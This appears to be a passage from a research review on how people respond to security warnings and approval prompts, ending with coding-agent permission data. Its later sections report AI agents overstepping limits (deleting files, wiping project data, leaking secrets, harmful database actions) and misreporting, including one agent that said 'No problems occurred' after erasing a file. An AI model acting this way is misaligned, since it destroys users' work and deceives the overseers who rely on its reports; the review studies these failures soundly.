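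Browsers were the first to fix the flaw. The attack could also target permission requests from websites, and Beer and colleagues list Firefox versions before 136 as affected. By late July 2025, Chrome and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, also had fixes. HotHardware's *Alarming TapTrap Attack Employs An Invisible UI Trick To Bypass Android Security* reported in 2025 that Google's own Android 15 and 16 were still vulnerable, and according to the technology company TecnetOne, Google planned a fix in a later system update. Users can protect themselves by turning off app animations in the accessibility settings.

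### The missing bank picture

A person on a forged login page knows they are about to type a password, but the page misrepresents who will receive it. Although a password is not an approval of one specific action, withholding it takes the same skill as refusing a false approval request. In both cases, the person must notice that something is wrong and then stop.

In the 2000s, Bank of America and several other companies had each customer choose a picture when registering, which the real website then displayed above the password box at every login. Customers were supposed to leave if the picture was missing. This was a weak form of trusted path, because a forged site can obtain and display the right picture by secretly relaying messages between the customer and the bank.

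Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested the simpler case in which the picture disappears. They invited 67 customers of one bank to a Harvard classroom building, paid them $25 each, and gave them errands to do on the bank's website. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played the role of a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor worried about password security. The connection was secure throughout, but the researchers made it look increasingly suspicious with each login:

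- They first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. All 63 people whose behavior they could verify typed the password anyway.
- They then replaced the picture with a maintenance notice, which misspelled the word "maintenance". Of 60 people, 58 typed the password, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts.
- Finally they showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. This time 30 of 57 went on to type the password.

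The warning page worked much better than the missing picture, but the comparison isn't fair because the order was fixed, and people who reached the warning had already seen two other signs of trouble.

### Does pretending make people careless?

Participants who used real accounts, with their own money at risk, were more cautious at the warning page. Eight of 22 continued, compared with 22 of 35 role-players. Across all three steps, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.037, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100).

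The result depends on which role-players are compared with the people who used real accounts. The people with real accounts were not significantly more careful than the role-players who had not read about password security (p = 0.184). This is the fairer test, because neither group received a security reminder and they differed mainly in whose account they used. The reminder doesn't seem to have helped, since 12 of the 17 people who had read it continued past the warning, compared with 10 of the 18 who had not. The study is therefore only weak evidence that role-playing makes people careless. The difference hardly matters for the missing picture, because 92% of the people with real accounts failed that test too.

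Andrew Patrick, in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), argued that even the real-account figures made people look more careless than they are. Participants were given written tasks in a university room by researchers who would not answer questions, and they may have logged in because they thought it was their job. Patrick also suspected that the most cautious people never took part. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and five said they couldn't remember their login details, which might have been an excuse.

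One reader, who worked with one of the researchers, replied that people often forget passwords and that caring about privacy is different from watching for security signs. The eight missing people could not have changed the main result. If they had all used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have typed their passwords. Testing Patrick's point about the setting required an experiment outside the classroom.

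Lee and Bauer ran an experiment in 2013, described in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. Their 482 participants used their own computers to log in to an invented bank, most of them over at least five days, and reported deposits that they later received as pay. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the security image, and 352 participants (73%) still typed their passwords. That is a smaller share than in the classroom, as Patrick would have predicted, but still a large majority.

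Lee and Bauer also tried eleven variations on the ordinary picture. Doubling the pay, warning people about recent attacks and making them click on the picture before logging in made no significant difference. Only making the picture blink had a significant effect. With the blinking picture, 24 of 42 people typed their passwords, compared with 30 of 40 with the ordinary one. This difference may well be due to chance, because eleven independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive. A version that combined blinking with other features also did no better than the ordinary picture.

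### Noticing and going ahead

Users have done better in other experiments. Lee and Bauer describe a study by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected forged login pages. The participants were computer science students who could earn bonus points for spotting attacks, and the researchers left out the 26% who didn't try. The result is therefore better evidence of what people can detect when they are rewarded for looking than of what they usually detect.

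Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015), in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, offered no reward for detection and still found a clear benefit on phones from showing users a picture they had chosen. Over a week, 221 people used a banking app for an invented bank. On the last day, a fake login screen appeared. All 56 people whose app had never used a picture typed in their passwords, which is unsurprising because the fake was an exact copy. Of the 165 who had chosen a picture, 82 refused to enter their passwords. The refusal rate did not differ significantly between fakes that showed no picture, the wrong picture or a maintenance message.

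The phone picture is also harder to copy, because the banking app stores it on the phone, where the operating system prevents other apps, including malicious ones, from reading it. Marforio and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a picture more easily on a small, simple screen. But nearly all the participants were 30 or younger, and the instructions had told them what a missing picture meant, so the one-half figure may be too optimistic for the general public.

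Many people who typed their passwords had seen that something was wrong. In a questionnaire after the phone study, 54% of those with a picture said they had noticed something unusual, and 36% of these had logged in anyway. Some explained that it was only a test and they had nothing to lose, while others assumed the app had a temporary bug. The first reason wouldn't apply to a real bank account, but the second would, since real apps have bugs too.

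Low stakes probably distort the clickjacking experiments less. Someone who notices a missing picture can weigh the risk and might stop if their savings depended on it. The people caught by the double click had no time to do so, because the window appeared between their two clicks. The random assignment shows that the trick caused those clicks and that a short delay prevented nearly all of them. The experiments don't show how often the trick would succeed in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the pages, chose the moment and attacked every person in the group.

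## Experiments on repeated warnings

Clickjacking gives people no time to read. Most security warnings stay on the screen until the person answers, but after a few repetitions many people stop taking the time to read them. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

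People may stop reading a repeated warning because they are habituated to it, because they are tired, or because they have concluded, perhaps correctly, that it isn't worth reading. Designers need to know which reason applies, since a new color might counteract habituation but will not reduce fatigue or false alarms.

### What happens in the brain

Researchers agree on nine or ten regular features of habituation but not on what explains them, according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019). Even single-celled organisms habituate, and ignoring harmless things lets an animal save energy for the things that matter.

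*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) explains why people respond less to repeated warnings. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. It automatically compares later images with that model and responds less if they match. If an image looks different, the response grows again, an effect called *sensitization*. The model fades during a break, so the response partly recovers. Because people don't choose to respond this way, the researchers conclude that willful carelessness is not the root cause of habituation.

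Brain scans show the decline. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, shows a weaker response when people see the same picture again, an effect called *repetition suppression*. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply at only the second exposure to a warning and fell further after that. The researchers also tested a *polymorphic* warning, which keeps changing its appearance. People habituated to it less than to an ordinary warning, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse pointers. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) reported the same advantage using eye tracking.

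Responses to alarming messages also decline with repetition. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary program windows, six times each. Warnings produced more activity in a few regions, including one that other researchers have linked to the anticipation of harm. But even there, the response to warnings declined about as much as the response to ordinary windows and kept declining through all six exposures.

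### Five days in the scanner

A single session cannot show whether people's response to warnings recovers overnight. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time each day for five days. The 2017 paper reports the same experiment, so the two are not independent evidence.

Each participant saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with 100 pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings looked the same every time. The other half appeared in four versions: with a warning symbol, with a red background, jiggling, or growing larger. Each picture stayed on screen for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was.

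Attention fell within each day and over the week. The average number of *fixations*, the points where the eyes rest, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each further viewing of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 with each further viewing of a changing one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the changing warnings did not produce a stronger overnight recovery.

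These measurements track attention rather than decisions, and a person might recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still correctly refuse. The conditions were also unusual, because participants saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner. The team's second experiment addressed both problems.

### Three weeks on a phone

The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told student participants that an unrelated organization ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, participants used their own phones to install and rank three apps from that day's category. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

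Most lists contained only harmless items, such as changing the wallpaper. Others contained one of four dangerous permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling browsing data. Participants had passed a quiz on these four and had been told not to install any app that requested any of them. They also knew that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

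Of the 134 people who started, 102 took part long enough to be included. They saw an average of 4.74 permission lists per weekday, and 2,695 of the 7,248 lists included a dangerous permission. The list always had the same design for 55 people, while for the other 47 it switched between 16 designs, half of them animated, with a new set of four every four days.

| Design of the list | Dangerous apps refused at the start | After three weeks |
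|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

With the fixed design, the share of dangerous apps that people let through rose from 13% to 45%. With the changing design, it rose to 24%. Because the researchers assigned people to the designs at random, the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that the changing appearance helped.

Breaks seem to have helped too. After a day or more without a warning, the odds that a person would refuse a dangerous app were about 2.2 times as high. This result is less certain because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that breaks make people less careful.

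The experiment resembles approving an agent's actions more closely than most laboratory work does, because participants had to find an occasional dangerous item in a routine list. But Vance and colleagues analyzed only the dangerous apps, so their figures include a catch rate but no *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that people refuse. A design that made people nervous about every app would also have raised the catch rate.

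### Harmless messages that look alike

Habituation to one thing can carry over to similar things, which psychologists call *generalization*. A person may therefore be habituated to a warning they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs.

After each picture, a small box reported the worker's score, and the worker had to click "continue". The box looked like the one Firefox shows when a website asks for the user's location. A security message replaced the score box either after the first picture, before the worker had seen any score boxes, or after the fifteenth, when the worker had dismissed 14.

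The location request closely resembled the score box, and about 25% of people accepted it after the first picture, compared with 46% after the fifteenth. Their reaction time also fell from roughly 4.2 seconds to 3.1. For a request to install a browser extension, which looked somewhat similar to the box, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, although this increase could be due to chance. There was no clear change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with embedded code.

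The comparison doesn't fully isolate appearance, because the four messages also asked for different things, and hardly anyone agreed to save the program even at the beginning. Some workers may also have learned where to click. Still, the result for the location request suggests a problem for any product that uses the same dialog for every request. If an agent uses identical boxes to ask to list a folder and to delete it, approving the harmless requests may make a person less attentive to the first dangerous one.

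### Tired, habituated or unconvinced

*Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes the usual definition of habituation, which excludes a decline in response caused by tired senses or muscles. Experimenters can distinguish habituation from fatigue by showing something new. A tired person should respond weakly to that too, whereas a habituated person should respond as strongly as at the start.

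In the Batman experiment, the new picture showed a yellow duck. People who saw it after the fifteenth picture reacted about as quickly as people who saw it after the first, so the researchers ruled out fatigue. That is reasonable for a task of about five minutes, but fatigue could still be a factor at the end of a programmer's working day, when fewer requests or a rest would be a better remedy than a redesigned dialog.

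People may also ignore warnings on purpose. Cormac Herley made the economic case for this in a 2009 paper subtitled *The Rational Rejection of Security Advice by Users*. Following security advice takes effort from everyone, while the attacks it would prevent harm only a few people, so the total effort can easily exceed the total harm. Vance and colleagues list this conscious choice as a separate reason why warnings fail.

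If reading a request takes ten seconds and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a person who reads them all spends almost 28 hours for each dangerous request they find. If the damage would take a day to repair, they would lose less time by not reading.

In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note that even experts dismiss warnings they understand if they consider them unimportant. Alhadeff and Blau, writing for the behavioral design organization ideas42, found that a major reason people ignore online warnings is that they commonly believe the warnings don't deserve attention. Changing a warning's color would give these people no reason to change their minds, but reducing false alarms would, because a warning would then be more likely to mean danger.

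Herley's reasoning is weaker when someone is trying to deceive the approver. An attacker who knows that a person approves everything has more reason to send a dangerous request, so the past rate of dangerous requests is a poor guide to the future. The loss may also fall on people other than the one who saves time by not reading. An employee who approves an agent's upload without reading the request could expose thousands of customers' records.

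The phone experiment cannot fully separate learned indifference from habituation. Nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed the dangerous apps, so they may have concluded that the warnings were empty. That could explain part of the decline in each group, but not why the students who saw changing designs refused so many more dangerous apps at the end.

### Making people handle the text

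A designer can make people interact with the important words in a dialog instead of changing the whole dialog. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Your Attention Please* on online workers who thought they were reviewing games. One game's website displayed a notice that Microsoft's Silverlight software was required, along with what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

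In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog, and each saw one of 12 designs. Some designs blocked the "install" option for a few seconds while an animation drew attention to the publisher's name. Another required people to *swipe*, or move the pointer across the name, and the most demanding made them retype it. In a second experiment with 573 people, the dialog asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer.

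Counting everyone who did not accept as a refusal gives the following rates for the plain dialog and the retyping design.

| Request | Design | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install software | Plain | 39% (34 of 87) | 37% (37 of 101) |
| | Retype the publisher | 68% (65 of 96) | 40% (34 of 84) |
| Grant access | Plain | 49% (40 of 81) | 43% (35 of 82) |
| | Retype the permission | 93% (26 of 28) | 77% (23 of 30) |

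With the plain installation dialog, people refused the misspelled publisher hardly more often than the real one, so their approval was almost no evidence of who had made the software. Retyping helped them tell the two apart. In the access experiment, much of the apparent gain came from people refusing requests in general, perhaps because typing was a nuisance. The catch rate was 93%, but 77% of harmless requests also failed.

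Reading the publisher's name also didn't guarantee a good decision. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software anyway, 23 correctly identified the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They paid attention but misjudged the risk, and a design that forces people to pay attention can't prevent that.

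### After twenty repetitions

The installation experiment showed each person only one dialog. To study repetition, the researchers asked 872 other people to answer as many pop-up boxes as they could in five minutes. At first the only answer was "Yes", and a line of text showed a count of the boxes. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

Only 14% of people who saw a plain dialog obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. Yellow text on a black background worked no better. With designs that made people wait, swipe or type, between 44% and 74% obeyed immediately, even after about 22 repetitions.

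Retyping worked best, but about a quarter of the people in that group still pressed "Yes" first, even after having to type out the instruction to press "No". Some may have copied the words without taking them in, while others may have wanted to continue, as did one participant who found the task fun. The result may also overstate how well these designs work, because annoyed users had more reason to try "No" as soon as it became available.

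The 2013 experiment could not measure how much repetition had reduced people's chance of noticing the change, because everyone had seen many dialog boxes before it. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who saw only a few. With a plain dialog, the share who noticed the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. The share did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

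*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The table shows the share of people who pressed "No" at the first opportunity.

| Boxes before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping still worked better than the plain dialog, but this time its benefit declined. The number of people who noticed fell from 51 of 93 to 32 of 87. Chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 2% of the time. The 2014 conclusion that the swipe design resists habituation is therefore doubtful. The replication did not include retyping.

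More than half of the people shown a plain dialog missed the change after seeing only one earlier dialog, so repetition cannot be the only reason. The instructions had told them to answer quickly, and many may never have read the line.

### When mistakes cost money

Participants in these tests lost nothing by clicking carelessly, so Busse and colleagues ran another experiment in which participants could lose money. Each of 1,236 online workers saw boxes blocking an inspirational quote. They were supposed to accept quotes signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some workers earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole amount if they accepted an unknown signature. Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone the full bonus.

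The risk of losing the bonus reduced the share of careless acceptances by 12 percentage points at the lower rate and 14 at the higher. People evidently have some control over how much attention they pay, even if habituation is automatic. Experiments without stakes may therefore exaggerate everyday carelessness. This one probably understates it, because answering the boxes was the workers' main task, whereas most people see a warning while trying to do something else.

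The share of careless acceptances with a plain dialog was 16 percentage points higher after 20 practice boxes than after one. Swiping offset nearly all of that increase, which fits the 2014 result better than it fits the team's own replication. However, the replication counted only the first response after a change, while the bonus experiment averaged responses over a longer series. Workers with more practice boxes also met fewer unknown signatures, so the 16-point increase reflects the rarity of danger as well as repetition.

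### Would the remedies stop a forger?

These remedies are all meant to make people read genuine warnings, but changing a warning's appearance could also help a forger. A user might notice a wrong font or misplaced button in a fake if the approval dialog always looked the same, but after seeing 16 designs, some of them animated, they may take the fake for another routine change.

Neither the 2015 experiments by Anderson and colleagues nor the scanner and phone experiments by Vance and colleagues tested whether varying the design of genuine warnings affects how often people refuse a forged one. A suitable test would show genuine warnings to two groups for several weeks, with a fixed design for one and a changing design for the other, then show both groups a forgery and count how many people in each refused it.

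Evidence suggests that a constant feature can help people spot fakes. In Marforio and colleagues' banking app, people could recognize a wrong picture only because the right one never changed. But people often overlook less personal differences. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharek, Swofford and Wogalter in which most participants clicked "OK" on both real and fake warnings, although the designs differed. If people rarely use a fixed design to spot fakes, giving it up would lose little protection. A designer could also vary the layout of the message while keeping a personal picture constant, but that combination would need to be tested separately.

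The 2013 installation experiment accidentally tested whether attention-forcing dialogs protect people from forgeries. The game's web page drew the "Windows" dialog, so every version was a forgery. When the dialog named Microsoft as the publisher, 64 of 101 people accepted the plain version and 50 of 84 accepted the version that made them retype the name. Retyping gave almost no protection because the people who built the fake had also chosen the name. The experiment isn't a fair measure of how well people detect forgeries when they are looking for them, because participants had no particular reason to suspect the dialog and the researchers counted these acceptances as correct decisions.

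Making users pay attention to a dialog can only help if its text is true, so the dialog needs *trusted rendering*, a description computed from the real action, as Weng requires. Even then, a forger could copy the dialog and leave out the swipe or the typing. Users would have to become suspicious because approving had become easier. The behavior of the customers who typed their passwords without seeing their bank picture suggests that many would not.

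## Records from browsers, phones and coding agents

Browser makers and AI companies can count how often people click "proceed" or "approve" in everyday use. They have a harder time telling how many of those clicks were wrong, because the records seldom show which requests were dangerous.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

When a browser suspects that a website is unsafe, it shows a full-page warning but usually lets the user continue. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted 25,405,944 such warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from users who agreed to share it. These were malware warnings, for sites that spread malicious software; phishing warnings, for sites that trick people into giving away passwords or other information; and SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the right website.

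| Warning | Browser | Warnings recorded | Share that users clicked past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| | Chrome | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| SSL | Firefox | 10,976 | 33.0% |
| | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

The counts include test versions of the browsers. The percentages come from the standard versions, except the one for Firefox's SSL warning, which comes from a test version.

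For malware and phishing, these numbers are close to a real catch rate, because both browsers used a Google list of dangerous sites whose errors Akhawe and Felt treat as negligible. People stayed away after about 93% of Firefox's malware warnings and 77% of Chrome's. Chrome's rate varied a lot from week to week, possibly because Chrome also warned people when a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a listed site. Users may have trusted the well-known site more than the warning. Firefox silently blocked such advertisements instead.

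Clicks past SSL warnings are harder to interpret because many of the warnings are false alarms. For example, a website's owner may have let the site's *certificate*, the file that proves its identity, expire. A person who clicks past a warning may have recognized a false alarm or may not have read the warning.

Of the people who clicked past Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through fastest and most often on the most common error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, continuing past 82% of these warnings compared with 57% for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But a person who visits the same harmless site every day would also click quickly, with good reason.

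Part of the difference between the browsers comes from how many warnings each one counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site and didn't repeat the warning, while Chrome asked every time. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but chooses to visit another site nine times. The same behavior would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

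### Why laboratory results looked worse

Before this study, many security experts believed that people ignore nearly all browser warnings. In an earlier study, *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information and showed them SSL warnings along the way. On a bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3. On a library's website, the figures ranged from 60% to 100%.

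Akhawe and Felt give two main reasons for the difference. First, browser makers had improved their warnings since 2009, partly in response to such studies. Firefox 2, for example, showed its warning in a small dialog box, while warnings in later versions filled the whole page. Second, being in a laboratory made people more likely to continue. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

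The field and laboratory results differ less than they seem to, however, because the most encouraging field results are for malware and phishing warnings, which Sunshine and colleagues didn't test. For SSL warnings alone, people continued past 33% in Firefox, well below the laboratory results, but past 70% in Chrome, well within the laboratory range. The field records therefore disprove the claim that people ignore all warnings, but not the claim that people ignored most SSL warnings, since Chrome's users did.

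### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), wrote a shorter text without technical terms and designed a new warning page. A bright blue button led back to safety, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing. In the summer of 2014, they randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to different combinations of text and design.

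| Text | Design | Users who stayed away | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text made almost no difference by itself, while the new design nearly doubled the share of people who stayed away. After Google released the gray version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main cause of the rise.

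The new text did not help people understand the threat much better. A survey asked what might happen if they ignored the warning and offered two answers. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, up from 38% with the old text but about the same as guessing. Most people also overestimated how much data was at risk.

A company can evidently change the approval rate by 25 percentage points or more by restyling the buttons. The new design steers people as a dark pattern does, but toward the safer choice. Felt and colleagues could not separate real attacks from false alarms, so some of the improvement may be people leaving harmless websites.

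More recent figures from Chrome measure how often people see a warning, not how they respond. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that Chrome would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public website without an encrypted connection, starting with version 154, planned for October 2026. When Google (2025) tested this setting, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. A programmer working with a coding agent may see more approval requests than that in an hour.

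### Permission requests on phones and websites

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or give up the app. In a 2012 study of these lists led by Adrienne Porter Felt, who also worked on both browser studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. An approval given this way is weak evidence of what the person wanted. Android later asked about sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needed them, so people could refuse one and still use the app.

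Websites also ask for permissions one at a time, and most people don't grant the most common one. *Shhh...be Quiet!* (2021), a study of Chrome, found that 74% of permission prompts asked to send notifications. Users granted 10% of these on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. gHacks' *Google is making permission prompts in Chrome less annoying* reports that in Google data from 2022, an average of 85% of users ignored or dismissed permission prompts.

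People who refuse often seem to have thought about it. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) combined 28 days of records from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome with answers from 25,706 users. Most of those users gave a rational reason for their decision, but they gave it afterwards, so some may have invented one to justify a quick click.

Because so many requests were unwanted, Chrome made some of them less prominent. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version used a quieter prompt if the website was among the 5% with the lowest grant rates, the user had denied three requests in a row within 28 days, or the user had chosen quieter prompts in the settings. The average denial rate fell by 30% and the average grant rate by only 5%. A later version uses machine learning on the user's device to decide when to quiet a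 prompt. In July 2026 Google announced a further change for phones. Android Authority reports that Chrome 155 on Android will replace the prominent notification prompt with a smaller one that lets people continue browsing.

Quieting permission prompts works in browsers because a website gets no permission if the user does nothing. An agent that needs approval usually stops until the person answers, so ignoring its request leaves the work unfinished. That gives people a reason to click "Approve" that they don't have when a news site asks to send notifications.

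### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, more than the 93% in the company's earlier article. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click by reflex. Users of the same product are willing to reject plans, but the difference between 3% and 39% doesn't show that people read plans and ignore commands. A person may reject a plan because it uses the wrong method or misses part of the task, even if they don't think it's dangerous. A plan also gives them much more to disagree with than a single command that carries out part of a plan they have already accepted.

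Many users have also arranged not to see some prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some rules allow any shell command. Others allow a program such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they are nearly as permissive. Anthropic reports 5% for the first kind and 43% for the second, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. About 48% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands if the figures cover all active users, or about 24% if they cover only those with rules.

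Other standing permissions are even more common. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off. The 97% covers only requests that still reached a person, so the share of all the agent's actions that a person considered must be much lower.

### Why approving nearly everything can be correct

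If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect approver would approve nearly all of them. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − d × c − (1 − d) × f

Here d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the catch rate, and f is the false refusal rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, d is 0.001, and catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

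Very different people can therefore have the same approval rate. The table shows three imaginary programmers who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and refuse 30.

| Approver | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes every danger | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Recognizes half | 5 of 10 | 25 of 990 | 97% | 50% |
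| Refuses at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% | 3% |

Anthropic's 97% is compatible with all three. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic knew this in a separate experiment, where most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

The formula also explains why Claude Code's 97% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for desktop notification requests. A website asks for something that mainly benefits the website, while an agent usually asks to do part of a job the user gave it, so people can be equally attentive in both cases and still give opposite answers.

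### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

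Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that caused harm with a severity of at least 7. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where an AI reviewer checks actions instead of the user. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged all 24 in each mode that did serious harm. If it flagged 381 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be seriously harmful. If it flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the share would be 2.4%. These percentages would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

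Anthropic does not report how many sessions its software flagged in each mode. Users also chose the mode themselves. Someone about to change a live database might prefer to approve each command, so manual sessions might involve riskier work. Or people might use auto mode for long tasks with more opportunities for error, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. Assigning users to the modes at random and counting harm across all their sessions would solve both problems.

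The figures show that serious unrequested harm occurs in sessions with manual approval. A person may not have clicked "Approve" on each harmful action, though, because a standing permission could have let some of them run.

A fair comparison would also need to specify how careful the human approver is. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. It wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

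### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

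Across the incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully undo the damage. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, which would have misled a user who relied on its account.

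User approval was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One person turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the person enough information to decide, for example because it showed the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" but not the code inside the file. The two groups overlap slightly.

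The 80 automatic approvals outnumber the 31 uninformative prompts, which suggests that much of the reported damage happened without anyone reading a request at the time. Better wording on the approval screen would not have helped in those cases. Neither group includes people who approved a clear request without reading it. That may happen often, but people who complain publicly about an agent have little reason to mention it.

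Like other incident reports, these don't give a failure rate. The count for each product also depends on how many people use it and how readily they complain, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show which is safer.

### How programmers say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some look only at particular details, such as the name of the file (32%) or the command or title (25%).

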